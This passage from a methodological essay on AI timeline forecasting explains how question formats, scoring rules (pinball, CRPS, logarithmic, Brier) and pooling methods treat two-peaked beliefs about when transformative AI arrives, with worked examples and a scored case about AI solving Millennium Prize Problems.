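| Chance in each decade from the 2020s to the 2060s | 25%, 25%, 0%, 25%, 25% | Yes |
| Chance in 2025–2050 and in 2050–2075 | 50%, 50% | No |
| Chance of each route, and the dates for each | 50% in 2028–2032, 50% in 2055–2065 | Yes |

Fixed-years questions can expose a gap when two of the years fall inside it, as 2037 and 2047 do. Two equal answers mean the forecaster puts no probability on the years in between. The analyst has to look at the raw answers to see this, because a gamma curve fitted by ESPAI's method to 50%, 50% and 100% puts nearly a quarter of its probability between 2037 and 2047.

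Extra quantiles help if they fall on both sides of the gap. In the running example, the forecaster's probability rises from 25% to 40% in little more than a year, then takes almost 26 years to reach 60%. Giving more quantiles takes respondents more effort, and surveys in other fields also ask for few. Health economists ask experts for distributions when trial data are missing, and *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* reviews how they do it. The studies that ask for values at set probabilities generally ask only for quartiles or a single range.

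#### Filling in bins

The other common approach in health economics is to divide the possible values into bins and let the expert spread probability over them. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* describes a version in which experts place chips on a chart. With 20 chips, each stands for 5%. The forecaster in the running example would put five chips on each of the 2020s, 2030s, 2050s and 2060s and leave the 2040s empty. Both the forecaster and the analyst can see the shape of the belief immediately, so the forecaster can correct it right away.

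The best-known evidence for bins concerns overconfidence. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 people in Pittsburgh to predict the high temperature a month ahead. Everyone answered in three formats. In one, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. In another, they gave the 5% and 95% points separately. In the third, called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), they assigned a probability to each of nine bins, from which the researchers calculated a 90% range. The 90% ranges from the first two formats contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, and those from the bins contained it 88% of the time.

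In a second experiment, about Washington, the figures were 29% for direct ranges and 74% for bins, a large improvement but still well short of 90%. Changing the number and spread of the bins had no clear effect on accuracy, though it did change the width of the ranges. Haran and colleagues think bins work because they make people consider values they would not otherwise have thought of. They also report that people who had used bins gave wider ranges when they went back to the ordinary format.

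Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt this interpretation. People may put a little probability in every bin, even bins they consider impossible, because they think they are supposed to. Their ranges would then widen and contain the true answer more often, without any change in how sure they felt. To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons ran ten experiments in which people predicted sports games or other people's preferences. Some filled in bins and some did not, and everyone then rated their confidence in their own best guess on the same scales. The researchers expected filling in bins to lower confidence, but it usually raised it and sometimes had no effect. The increase apparently occurred because spreading probability around a best guess reinforced that guess. In a separate test, they failed to reproduce the carry-over to later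 answers.

The two sets of results can both be right, since one measures how often a range contains the truth and the other measures how confident people feel. Together they weaken the case for using bins to correct overconfidence. The case for using bins to record a gap is separate and rests mostly on arithmetic, because these experiments were not designed to test whether people with two-peaked beliefs would report two peaks. If Hu and Simmons are right that people feel they should put something in every bin, a forecaster might give the 2040s a few per cent just because the bin is there. The gap would then look shallower than it is, but it would still be visible, whereas three quartiles would not show it.

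Wide bins can hide the gap completely, as the two 25-year bins in the table do, but narrow bins are more work. *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus*, which compared methods for assessing health technology, found that the finer histogram seemed to give more precise results but was harder to understand than a form with four fixed intervals. It recommends the simpler form for most medical respondents. AI researchers and professional forecasters could probably use the finer one.

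#### Asking about routes, and asking "ever?" first

A survey could also ask how likely each route is and then when AI would arrive by that route. This comes closest to how Demski described his own timelines. It does not force a gap into anyone's curve, because the combined curve has a single peak if a forecaster's dates for the two routes overlap enough. LEAP partly takes this approach. It describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asks how likely its panel is to choose each description when that date comes. Murphy and colleagues report that experts gave, on average, 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress. The question does not ask for arrival dates under each description.

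Naming the routes could change people's answers by making them think about those routes. Respondents may have given later dates on the FAOL question because they had just been thinking about surgeons and truck drivers, and a survey that opened with "suppose deep learning hits a wall" could have a similar effect. Giving random groups different descriptions, as ESPAI does with its two forms, would at least show how large the effect was.

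LEAP's 2026 question about AGI deals with the separate problem of "never" by asking for two answers. Panelists first gave the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then the year, assuming it happens (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who thinks AGI may never come can now say so without inventing a date thousands of years away. Analysts can also tell whether a late forecast reflects doubt that AGI will come or an expectation that it will take a long time.

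The second part of that question still produces three quartiles, so a gap in the middle would go unnoticed. Also asking for the chance of arrival between 2035 and 2050, for instance, could reveal it. The forecaster in the running example would say 0%, while someone whose belief was a bell curve with the same quartiles would say about 26%.

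## How forecasts of a date are scored

If transformative AI arrives, ranking the forecasters who predicted its date will require a formula that gives each forecast a penalty based on the actual date. Forecasters who know the formula can choose the date with the lowest expected penalty. For a two-peaked belief, that date depends heavily on the formula.

### When a forecaster may give only one date

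If the forecast is *x* and the actual date is *y*, the squared error is (*x* − *y*)². Its expected value is lowest when *x* is the mean of the distribution for *y*. In the running example, the expected squared error is the variance, about 230, plus (*x* − 2045)², so the best forecast is 2045.

Absolute error, the distance in years between *x* and *y*, is lowest on average when *x* is a median. Moving the answer a year later adds a year of error if AI has already arrived by then and removes a year if it hasn't, so moving it later reduces the expected error until the two are equally likely. In the running example, any answer *x* in the gap from 2032 to 2055 is on average *x* − 2030 years from the fast route and 2060 − *x* years from the slow one. The expected error is therefore ½(*x* − 2030) + ½(2060 − *x*) = 15 years for every date in the gap.

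An all-or-nothing score gives credit only if AI arrives within a set time of the forecast date. If that limit is one year either way, the best forecasts are dates around the mode, which is on the fast route.

| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of being within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 455 | 15.5 years | 25% |
| 2032 | 399 | 15 years | 12.5% |
| 2045 | 230 | 15 years | 0% |
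| 2060 | 455 | 16.3 years | 10% |

A generous tolerance can also make an impossible year the best answer. If an answer within 15 years counts as a hit, the best answer is 2043, because the window then covers the entire fast route and the first three years of the slow one, giving it a 65% chance of being a hit.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that point forecasts are useful only if forecasters are told beforehand either how they will be scored or which summary to report. Otherwise, the forecaster in the running example could defend 2030, 2032 or 2045, and nobody could fairly say which was most accurate.

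Several scores can suit the same summary, so naming the summary doesn't settle which score to use. Gneiting gives the full family of scores for which the mean is the best answer. Each has the form φ(*y*) − φ(*x*) − φ′(*x*)(*y* − *x*), where φ is a curve that bends upwards, and φ(*x*) = *x*² gives squared error. The scores that suit the median include absolute error on any scale that keeps dates in order. The median therefore remains the best answer under absolute error when the wait is measured on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts the same at any distance. But the mean is no longer the best answer under squared error on that scale. In the running example, counting from the start of 2027, the best answer is a wait of 9.5 years, or mid-2036, which also falls in the gap.

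#### Why no score works for the mode or the spread

Under an all-or-nothing score, the best answer gets closer to the mode as the tolerance shrinks, but at zero tolerance no exact date has any chance of being right. According to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021), Heinrich proved in 2014 that no score makes the mode the uniquely best answer for every possible probability curve.

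A small change to the running example suggests why. Suppose the forecaster moves 0.1% of the probability onto a single day in 2045. That day now has a density of about 36% a year, far above the fast route's 12.5%, so it becomes the mode. Yet the expected score of any answer barely changes, because it averages over all outcomes and 99.9% of the probability is where it was. Organisers can still reward the most likely calendar year or decade by giving credit for naming the right one, but the best answer then depends on how they divide up the calendar.

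The spread can't be scored fairly on its own, for a simpler reason. If one answer has the best expected score under two different beliefs, it also has the best expected score under any mixture of them, because the expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of the other two. But two forecasts centred on 2030 and 2060 may each have a standard deviation of one year, while an equal mixture of them has a standard deviation of 15. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) lists the variance among the summaries that, for this reason, no score can reward. A score can fairly grade the two numbers in "2045, give or take 15 years" together, but not the 15 alone.

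### Scoring quantiles

LEAP grades its quantile forecasts with what statisticians call the pinball score. For a quantile with probability α, a forecast *q* and an actual date *y*, the penalty is

- α × (*y* − *q*) if AI arrives after *q*;
- (1 − α) × (*q* − *y*) if it arrives before *q*.

The score penalizes a forecast of the 25% quantile by 0.75 for each year it is too late and 0.25 for each year it is too early. More generally, for the α quantile, moving the forecast date *q* slightly later raises the penalty at rate 1 − α if AI arrives before *q* and lowers it at rate α if AI arrives after *q*. These effects balance on average when the chance of arrival by *q* is α, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the date by which they believe AI has an α chance of arriving.

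The pinball score needs no fitted curve, which is useful when forecasters supply only three numbers, but it doesn't measure the rest of their forecast. The two-peaked forecaster and a forecaster with a bell curve can both report quartiles of 2030, 2045 and 2060, as in the earlier example, and get identical penalties whatever happens. The three penalties add up to 15 if AI arrives in 2030 or 2060, but only 7.5 if it arrives in 2045, a year the two-peaked forecaster had ruled out.

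The score can still be proper. Gneiting points out that any score suited to a summary also gives a proper score for whole distributions when it is applied to each distribution's summary. Honest reporting is then a best strategy, but every other distribution with the same summary scores equally well. A score is strictly proper if the true distribution has a better expected score than every other distribution.

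### Scoring the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper for the distributions considered here. The CRPS compares the forecaster's cumulative curve with what happened:

CRPS = ∫ (*G*(*t*) − *A*(*t*))² d*t*

Here *G*(*t*) is the forecast probability that AI has arrived by date *t*, and *A*(*t*) is 0 before AI arrives and 1 afterwards. The formula squares the difference between the two at each date and adds up the squares over time. The result is in years, and lower is better. If a forecaster puts all their probability on one date, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

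The squared difference at a single date is the Brier score, the usual penalty for a yes-or-no forecast. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance gets a score of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for "will it have arrived by this date?" over every possible date.

The logarithmic score is ln *g*(*y*), where *g*(*y*) is the probability density the forecaster gave to *y*, the date when AI arrived. Higher scores are better. The score depends only on the density at *y*, so a forecaster gets no credit for having put a lot of probability on the year before.

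Suppose one forecaster reports the honest two-peaked distribution and another spreads their probability evenly from the start of 2028 to the start of 2065. The even spread puts 62% of its probability in the empty years. If the two-peaked belief is correct, the logarithmic scores are easy to work out:

- Two-peaked: ½ ln(0.125) + ½ ln(0.05) = ½(−2.08 − 3.00) = −2.54.
- Even spread: ln(1/37) = −3.61.

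The difference of 1.07 means that, on geometric average, the honest forecast gives the actual date nearly three times the density that the even spread does.

For the CRPS, let *F*(*t*) be the true chance that AI has arrived by date *t*. The expected Brier score at that date is *F*(1 − *G*)² + (1 − *F*)*G*², which simplifies to *F*(1 − *F*) + (*G* − *F*)². The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the penalty for reporting a curve *G* that differs from *F*. An honest forecaster reports *G* = *F*, so only the first term remains. It adds up to 0.67 years over the fast route, 1.67 over the slow route, and 23 × ¼ = 5.75 over the gap, where *F* is always ½, for a total of 8.1 years.

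The even spread has an expected CRPS of about 9.4. This is the same 8.1 plus the error from its wrong curve, which adds 0.20 over the fast route, 0.89 over the gap and 0.18 over the slow route.

The CRPS penalizes filling the gap only mildly because it compares cumulative curves. The even spread's cumulative curve rises from 11% to 73% across the gap, while the true one stays at 50%. The curves cross within the gap and are never more than 39 percentage points apart. Squaring makes these differences smaller still, so the penalty averages about 0.04 a year across the gap. A date in the gap is also reasonably close to both routes, and the CRPS penalizes near misses less than distant ones.

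Scores for particular outcomes look stranger than the averages:

| AI arrives in | CRPS, two-peaked | CRPS, even spread | Log score, two-peaked | Log score, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7.4 | 10.4 | −2.08 | −3.61 |
| 2045 | 6.9 | 3.1 | minus infinity | −3.61 |
| 2060 | 8.2 | 8.0 | −3.00 | −3.61 |
| Expected, if the two-peaked belief is right | 8.1 | 9.4 | −2.54 | −3.61 |

The two-peaked forecaster gets a better CRPS if AI arrives in 2045, a year they called impossible, than if it arrives in the middle of either route. If it arrives in 2060, they score slightly worse than someone who gave that year about half as much probability. Forecasters still get the best CRPS on average by reporting what they believe, but AI arrives only once, so the worse forecaster could easily get the better score.

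The logarithmic score is therefore much better at distinguishing a real gap from a smear, but a single arrival in a year that a forecaster gave zero probability scores minus infinity, and no later success can offset that. To prevent this, organisers can require every forecaster to spread, say, 1% of their probability evenly over the whole range. In the running example, this lowers the honest forecaster's expected score by less than 0.01 and limits the worst score for an arrival in the gap to about −8.2.

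People may also disagree about when transformative AI arrived. The two-peaked forecaster's logarithmic score is −2.08 if the judges choose a date just before the start of 2032, but minus infinity if they choose one just after it. The CRPS is about 6.9 either way. The logarithmic score also needs a density, so using it on three quartiles would mostly grade the curve an analyst drew through them. It suits forecasters who supply a full distribution for a clearly dated event, while the CRPS is safer for a vague milestone.

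Both scores are hard to apply when AI might never arrive. The CRPS becomes infinite if AI never arrives and the forecaster gave any nonzero probability that it would. Organisers usually avoid this by choosing a last date and treating everything after it, including "never", as one outcome.

### The scores that forecasters face in practice

Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities, the pinball score for quantiles and squared error for single numbers. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by giving their mean on single-number questions and their median as the middle answer on quantile questions.

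Metaculus, a public forecasting site, bases its scores on the logarithmic score. It compares each forecaster's result with that of a flat forecast or with other forecasters' results on the same question.

A proper score encourages honesty only if the reward rises in a straight line with the score. Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for top performers can push people towards more extreme forecasts. Suppose ten forecasters hold the two-peaked belief and compete for one prize, which goes to the best logarithmic score. If they are all honest, they tie, and each can expect a tenth of the prize. But one of them could put all their probability on the fast route, which gives those years a density of 25% instead of 12.5%. That forecaster wins outright if the fast route happens, so their expected share of the prize rises from 10% to 50%. Otherwise they score minus infinity, which is no worse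 for them than coming second, because only the best score wins a prize.

The others have similar reasons to put all their probability on one route. If five choose the fast route and five the slow one, the organisers might conclude that the experts disagree, even though all ten believe the same thing. A lottery can avoid this if each person's chance of winning changes linearly with the difference between their score and the others' average. LEAP pays its experts a flat $2,000 a year and adds prizes for accuracy, but its 2025 paper does not give the full prize formula.

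### A resolved case: AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

Nobody can yet score forecasts of transformative AI, but one of LEAP's forecasts about a narrower milestone has been tested early. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems chosen in 2000 by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 10% or less and another quarter gave at least 50%.

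AI reached the milestone within about a year. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers on 21 November.

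Scored on either result, the 2030 forecasts come out as follows. A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Forecast for the end of 2030 | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (lower quartile) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% (median) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% (upper quartile) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The median forecast scored much worse than a forecast of 50%, which always gets a penalty of 0.25. Someone who gave 20% and believed it would have expected a penalty of 0.16 on average. The medians for the 2027 and 2040 questions score 0.81 and 0.16, but these scores are not extra evidence, because the same event decided all three questions.

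The "no" column is there because the question depends on more than a correct proof. Under the terms Murphy and colleagues give, the answer is "yes" if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial AI help. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced the solution without AI. If the institute makes no credible report, the answer is "no".

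The Clay Mathematics Institute has welcomed both results but has not finished evaluating either. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled. On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance, and defended the institute's "unhurried" process for judging solutions. The terms require only a report, not a prize, so "yes" by 2030 looks very likely. However, Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it holds up, specialists may doubt that proving the hypothesis required AI, although the Navier–Stokes result could still settle the question.

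Some low forecasts were partly about these rules. LEAP found that many sceptical respondents pointed to the minimum two-year wait between publishing a solution and receiving the prize, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible whatever AI achieved. They may have been wrong about the question's terms rather than about AI, and a Brier score does not separate the two errors. Nor does it measure the quality of the reasoning behind high forecasts. Many respondents who gave high probabilities cited a January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. The problem was solved, but by OpenAI.

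One surprise is weak evidence that the panel was badly calibrated, since events with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time, but a second forecast strengthens it. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, later gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The same group had largely agreed with the experts' 10% for a first solution by the end of 2027. Anyone who held both views gave about a 1% chance to what happened. People noticed these striking cases afterwards, so 1% overstates the failure, but the cases still suggest that forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

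Williams also mentions the mathematician Terence Tao's speculation that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. That is about 23 years late, but we can't tell whether 2050 was a median, a mean or just a plausible year, so we can infer little from the error about what Tao believed.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a forecast gets a score. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge's proof does not qualify because a person and an AI found it together and it was released as code. The combined forecast of the question's 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030 and a median of December 2035. The question's range starts in 2030 and treats all earlier dates as one outcome, so a forecast would get the same score for a qualifying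 solution in 2027 as for one in 2029.

### When nobody can check the answer, or collect the reward

Forecasters may wait decades to be paid for a correct date, and this delay can distort even a proper score. Suppose the organisers pay the forecaster in the running example when AI arrives, and the forecaster discounts future money at 5% a year. At the start of 2027, a dollar due in 2030 is worth about 86 cents to the forecaster, and a dollar due in 2060 about 20 cents. Scores on the fast route therefore matter to the forecaster over four times as much as scores on the slow one, and the forecaster does best by reporting an 81% chance of the fast route instead of the true 50%. Organisers can correct this by adding interest, if forecasters trust them to pay in 2060.

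Extinction is the extreme case, because the payment in that future is worth nothing. A forecaster who believes and reports a 10% chance of extinction gets a Brier penalty of 0.01 in every future where someone survives to calculate it, while a forecast of 0% gets a penalty of 0 in all of those futures. Under a score that depends on the outcome, a forecaster therefore always does better by giving a lower number.

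Forecasts of distant dates can be partly scored early, since each year without transformative AI settles one more piece of the CRPS. But interim scores depend heavily on which route is ahead. If nothing has happened by the start of 2037, the two-peaked forecaster will have a penalty of 1.6 years and the even-spread forecaster only 0.2. If AI then arrives in 2060, their final scores will be nearly equal.

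Some outcomes may be hard to measure even after they happen, such as how capable AI has become by 2030. For these, LEAP plans to ask its panel at the time for the best estimate of the true value, and to grade the old forecasts against it. This method cannot grade forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to make the estimate.

Murphy and colleagues also discuss methods that grade forecasters against each other and so need no outcome. In one, reciprocal scoring, organisers put the same question to two groups of skilled forecasters, and each person predicts the other group's median answer. That median is available immediately, so organisers can grade the prediction with any ordinary score. If forecasters expect the other group to reason carefully from the evidence, their best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

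This method's weakness is that it rewards forecasters for predicting other people's opinions. A forecaster who believes the risk of extinction is 30%, but expects the other group to say 3%, should answer 3%. If both groups make the same mistake, everyone still scores well. For dates, the method can also recreate the original problem. If a forecaster thinks the other group's median is equally likely to be 2030 or 2060, the best answer under squared error is again 2045.

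Another method is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel say the risk of extinction is above 10%, when everyone had predicted that 20% would. They each score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and the rest score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so they expect it to be more common than the rest of the panel does. An honest answer therefore has the best chance of being more common than predicted.

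In a related method, choice matching, part of a person's reward depends on how well the people who chose the same answer predicted the panel's answers. Both methods rely on conditions that AI forecasting may not meet. Prelec's proof assumes a large panel whose members start from the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, but people who disagree about AI risk often start from very different assumptions. Even if everyone reports honestly, the group can still be wrong. LEAP used none of these methods in its first three surveys, and the Forecasting Research Institute has been running experiments to find out which best rewards accuracy and is still clear to the people being graded.

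## Combining many forecasters into one forecast

The date a survey publishes usually comes from a pooled distribution, which combines every respondent's distribution. An analyst can average those distributions in two basic ways, and the two methods may give different sets of possible years.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging years

Suppose one forecaster is certain of the fast route and spreads their probability evenly from the start of 2028 to the start of 2032. Another is certain of the slow route and spreads theirs evenly from 2055 to 2065.

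For each date, the analyst can average the two forecasters' probabilities that AI has arrived by then. Statisticians call the result a linear pool. At the start of 2030, the fast forecaster gives 50% and the slow one gives 0%, so the pool is 25%. From 2032 to 2055, they give 100% and 0%, so the pool stays at 50%. The pooled distribution is the same as the one in the running example.

Alternatively, the analyst can use quantile averaging, which takes each probability and averages the dates at which the two forecasters reach it. The fast forecaster reaches 50% in 2030 and the slow one in 2060, so the pool reaches 50% in 2045. More generally, they reach probability *p* at 2028 + 4*p* and 2055 + 10*p*, and the average of those dates is 2041.5 + 7*p*. The pooled distribution is therefore spread evenly from mid-2041 to mid-2048, a period both forecasters had ruled out.

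| | Years with any probability | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast forecaster | 2028–2032 | 2030 | 1.2 years |
| Slow forecaster | 2055–2065 | 2060 | 2.9 years |
| Averaged probabilities | 2028–2032 and 2055–2065 | 2045 | 15.2 years |
| Averaged years | mid-2041 to mid-2048 | 2045 | 2.0 years |

The two methods always give the same mean, but averaging years gives a narrower distribution. Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the spread from averaging years does not depend on how far apart the forecasters are. If the slow forecaster moved their dates a century later, to 2155–2165, the averaged years would still cover only seven years, from mid-2091 to mid-2098.

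If one of the two forecasters is right, with equal odds for each, the forecast made by averaging their years gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity whichever one is right. Its expected CRPS is 13.8 years, compared with 8.1 for the forecast made by averaging their probabilities. Even the flat spread from 2028 to 2065 did better than the averaged years, at 9.4.

Averaging several people's median years means averaging quantiles at the 50% level. Cooke reports that in studies where experts estimated quantities that researchers could check, the mean of the experts' medians missed the true value by 63% on geometric average, while the median of the linear pool missed it by 43%.

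Averaging years can also put probability in a gap where every forecaster puts none. Suppose two forecasters both hold the two-peaked belief, but one gives the fast route 50% and the other gives it 55%. At cumulative probabilities between 50% and 55%, the first forecaster's year is on the slow route and the second's is on the fast one. Averaging these years puts 5% of the probability in roughly the last eight months of 2043, which is inside the gap. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the fast route 52.5% and leaves the gap empty.

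Averaging dates causes a worse problem when a forecaster thinks transformative AI may never arrive. If one forecaster gives "never" a 60% chance, they have no date for the 50% level, so the average has none either, however many other people are in the panel. The pooled chance of "never" is then the highest that any member gives. Averaging probabilities instead gives the average chance of "never".

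### When averaging years is the better method

Averaging years makes sense when forecasters are estimating the same thing and differ only by chance. Suppose several analysts fit the same model to different samples of data. Each gets a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, which is the right width, but sampling error scatters the centres of their curves around 2040 with a standard deviation of four years. Averaging years cancels the errors and gives a bell curve centred near 2040 with the correct standard deviation of five years. Averaging probabilities keeps the scatter and gives a standard deviation of about 6.4 years, which is too wide.

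Averaging probabilities preserves the differences between forecasts because it treats them as alternative possible futures. Averaging years treats each forecast as an imperfect version of one underlying distribution, so it removes the differences as noise. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing between the methods based on which of these assumptions fits the forecasts when the methods can't be tested on past data.

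A general argument against averaging probabilities also comes from *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010), which proves that if several different forecasts are each well calibrated, any weighted average of them is not. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster knows only this and always says 50%. Another has a good instrument and says 90% on half the days and 10% on the others, and it rains at those rates. Their average is 70% or 30%, but it rains on 90% of the days when the average is 70%. The average is underconfident because it dilutes the better-informed forecast. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies a similar result to forecasts of when an event will happen, where pooling two calibrated forecasts gives a distribution that is too wide.

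These results do not show that averaging years is well calibrated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) finds that its calibration is better than that of averaging probabilities under some conditions, but still unsatisfactory. The results also assume that each forecaster is well calibrated. If each person's range is too narrow, the extra width from averaging probabilities can correct some of the overconfidence.

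The evidence from real forecasts is mixed:

- Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, tested both methods on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better, even where the averaged probabilities were already overconfident.
- Cooke compared the methods in 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields with known answers. A statistical test rejected the calibration of the averaged quantiles in 28 studies, but of the averaged probabilities in only two. Only 26% of the experts passed the same test individually.
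- Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, review studies of electricity prices, which favour different methods, and one of wave heights, which found little difference. They propose a compromise between the two methods, but it needs past data to set the balance.
- Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, report that averaged probabilities tend to be too wide for short-term forecasts of outbreaks. For longer-term COVID-19 predictions, where the individual models were more overconfident, the best method was a linear pool that left out extreme values.

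Forecasts of transformative AI have more in common with Cooke's studies and the longer-term COVID-19 predictions than with quarterly economic forecasts. They rely on judgement, look far ahead, and come from people who haven't been able to learn from repeated results. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about whether present methods are nearly enough, and averaging their dates gives a date in between that neither view predicts. Averaging probabilities is therefore the better default for AI timelines. Some of the spread among forecasts is still noise, since changing the form of the question moved ESPAI's HLMI date by 17 years. Averaging probabilities preserves that noise along with the real disagreement.

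Averaging probabilities also makes the result depend on who is on the panel. If organisers recruit three forecasters who are certain of the fast route for every one who is certain of the slow route, the average probability of the fast route is 75%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. LEAP weights its experts to match the population it invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, were 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues found that correcting for this made no meaningful difference to the overall results.

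### The median and the geometric mean of odds

Instead of averaging, an analyst can take the median of the forecasters' probabilities at each date. Hora and colleagues (2013) prove in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that under certain conditions this gives the same distribution as taking the median date at each probability. The two methods agree when there is an odd number of forecasters and their curves rise steadily. In the two-forecaster example, the result still depends on whether the analyst combines probabilities or dates, because the median of two numbers is by convention their average.

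The median's main advantage is that a few extreme answers barely affect it. Hora and colleagues also show that the median is better calibrated than averaged probabilities when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated.

The median's main disadvantage is that it can erase a minority view. If three of five forecasters are certain of the fast route and two of the slow one, the median curve is the fast forecasters' curve, and the slow route disappears. If one of the three then switches to the slow route, the median switches entirely, while the average probability of the fast route falls only from 60% to 40%. In this case the median avoids impossible years by hiding the disagreement.

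The geometric mean of odds combines forecasts as odds instead of probabilities. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 10% is 1 to 9 and 1% is 1 to 99. The analyst multiplies the *n* forecasters' odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability. Forecasts of 10% and 1% combine to odds of √(1/9 × 1/99), or about 1 to 30, which is a probability of 3.2%. Their ordinary average is 5.5%.

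Supporters of this method say that ordinary averages ignore information in extreme forecasts. Adamczewski illustrates this by changing the 1% forecast to 0.1%. The ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, although one forecaster now thinks the event is a tenth as likely. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average when someone has two experts and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability is ½ × 10% + ½ × 1% = 5.5%. On this view, an extreme forecast may only show that the forecaster is overconfident, yet the geometric mean gives that forecaster a lot of influence. If one expert says 10% and the other says one in a million, the geometric mean is about 0.03%, while the ordinary average is about 5%.

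When forecasts are combined by multiplying their odds, a forecast of exactly 0% makes the combined forecast 0% whatever everyone else says, because its odds are zero. A forecast of 100% has infinite odds and makes the combined forecast 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined, as it would be for the two forecasters at every date from 2032 to 2055.

This makes the method unusable on the raw ESPAI data. Adamczewski found that in nearly every year, many respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Better curve fitting would not solve the problem, because many people entered 0% or 100% themselves. Computers also introduce a bias, because they round a very high probability up to exactly 1 but can store an equally extreme low probability without rounding it down to 0.

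The usual fix is to limit extreme values, for instance by treating anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%. But the result depends heavily on the chosen limits. For both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary average roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. Adamczewski thinks those limits are too severe, especially because half the survey's respondents were asked for the dates by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance.

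Averaging years fails on the ESPAI data too, because some people gave enormous numbers that would push the mean date for almost any probability of arrival impossibly far into the future. Adamczewski therefore had two practical options, averaging the probabilities or taking the median.

### What pooling does to the ESPAI dates

Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities and kept HLMI and FAOL separate. Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions with equal weight and took the median. The table uses his recalculation of the Grace curves, which gives FAOL a 50% chance by 2110 rather than the published 2116.

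| 2023 survey | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's 80% year is earlier than those for HLMI and FAOL. Averaging the two curves could not have produced this, because the average of two curves always lies between them. His distribution is also narrower, rising from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI and 792 for FAOL, even though it combines two questions with very different answers.

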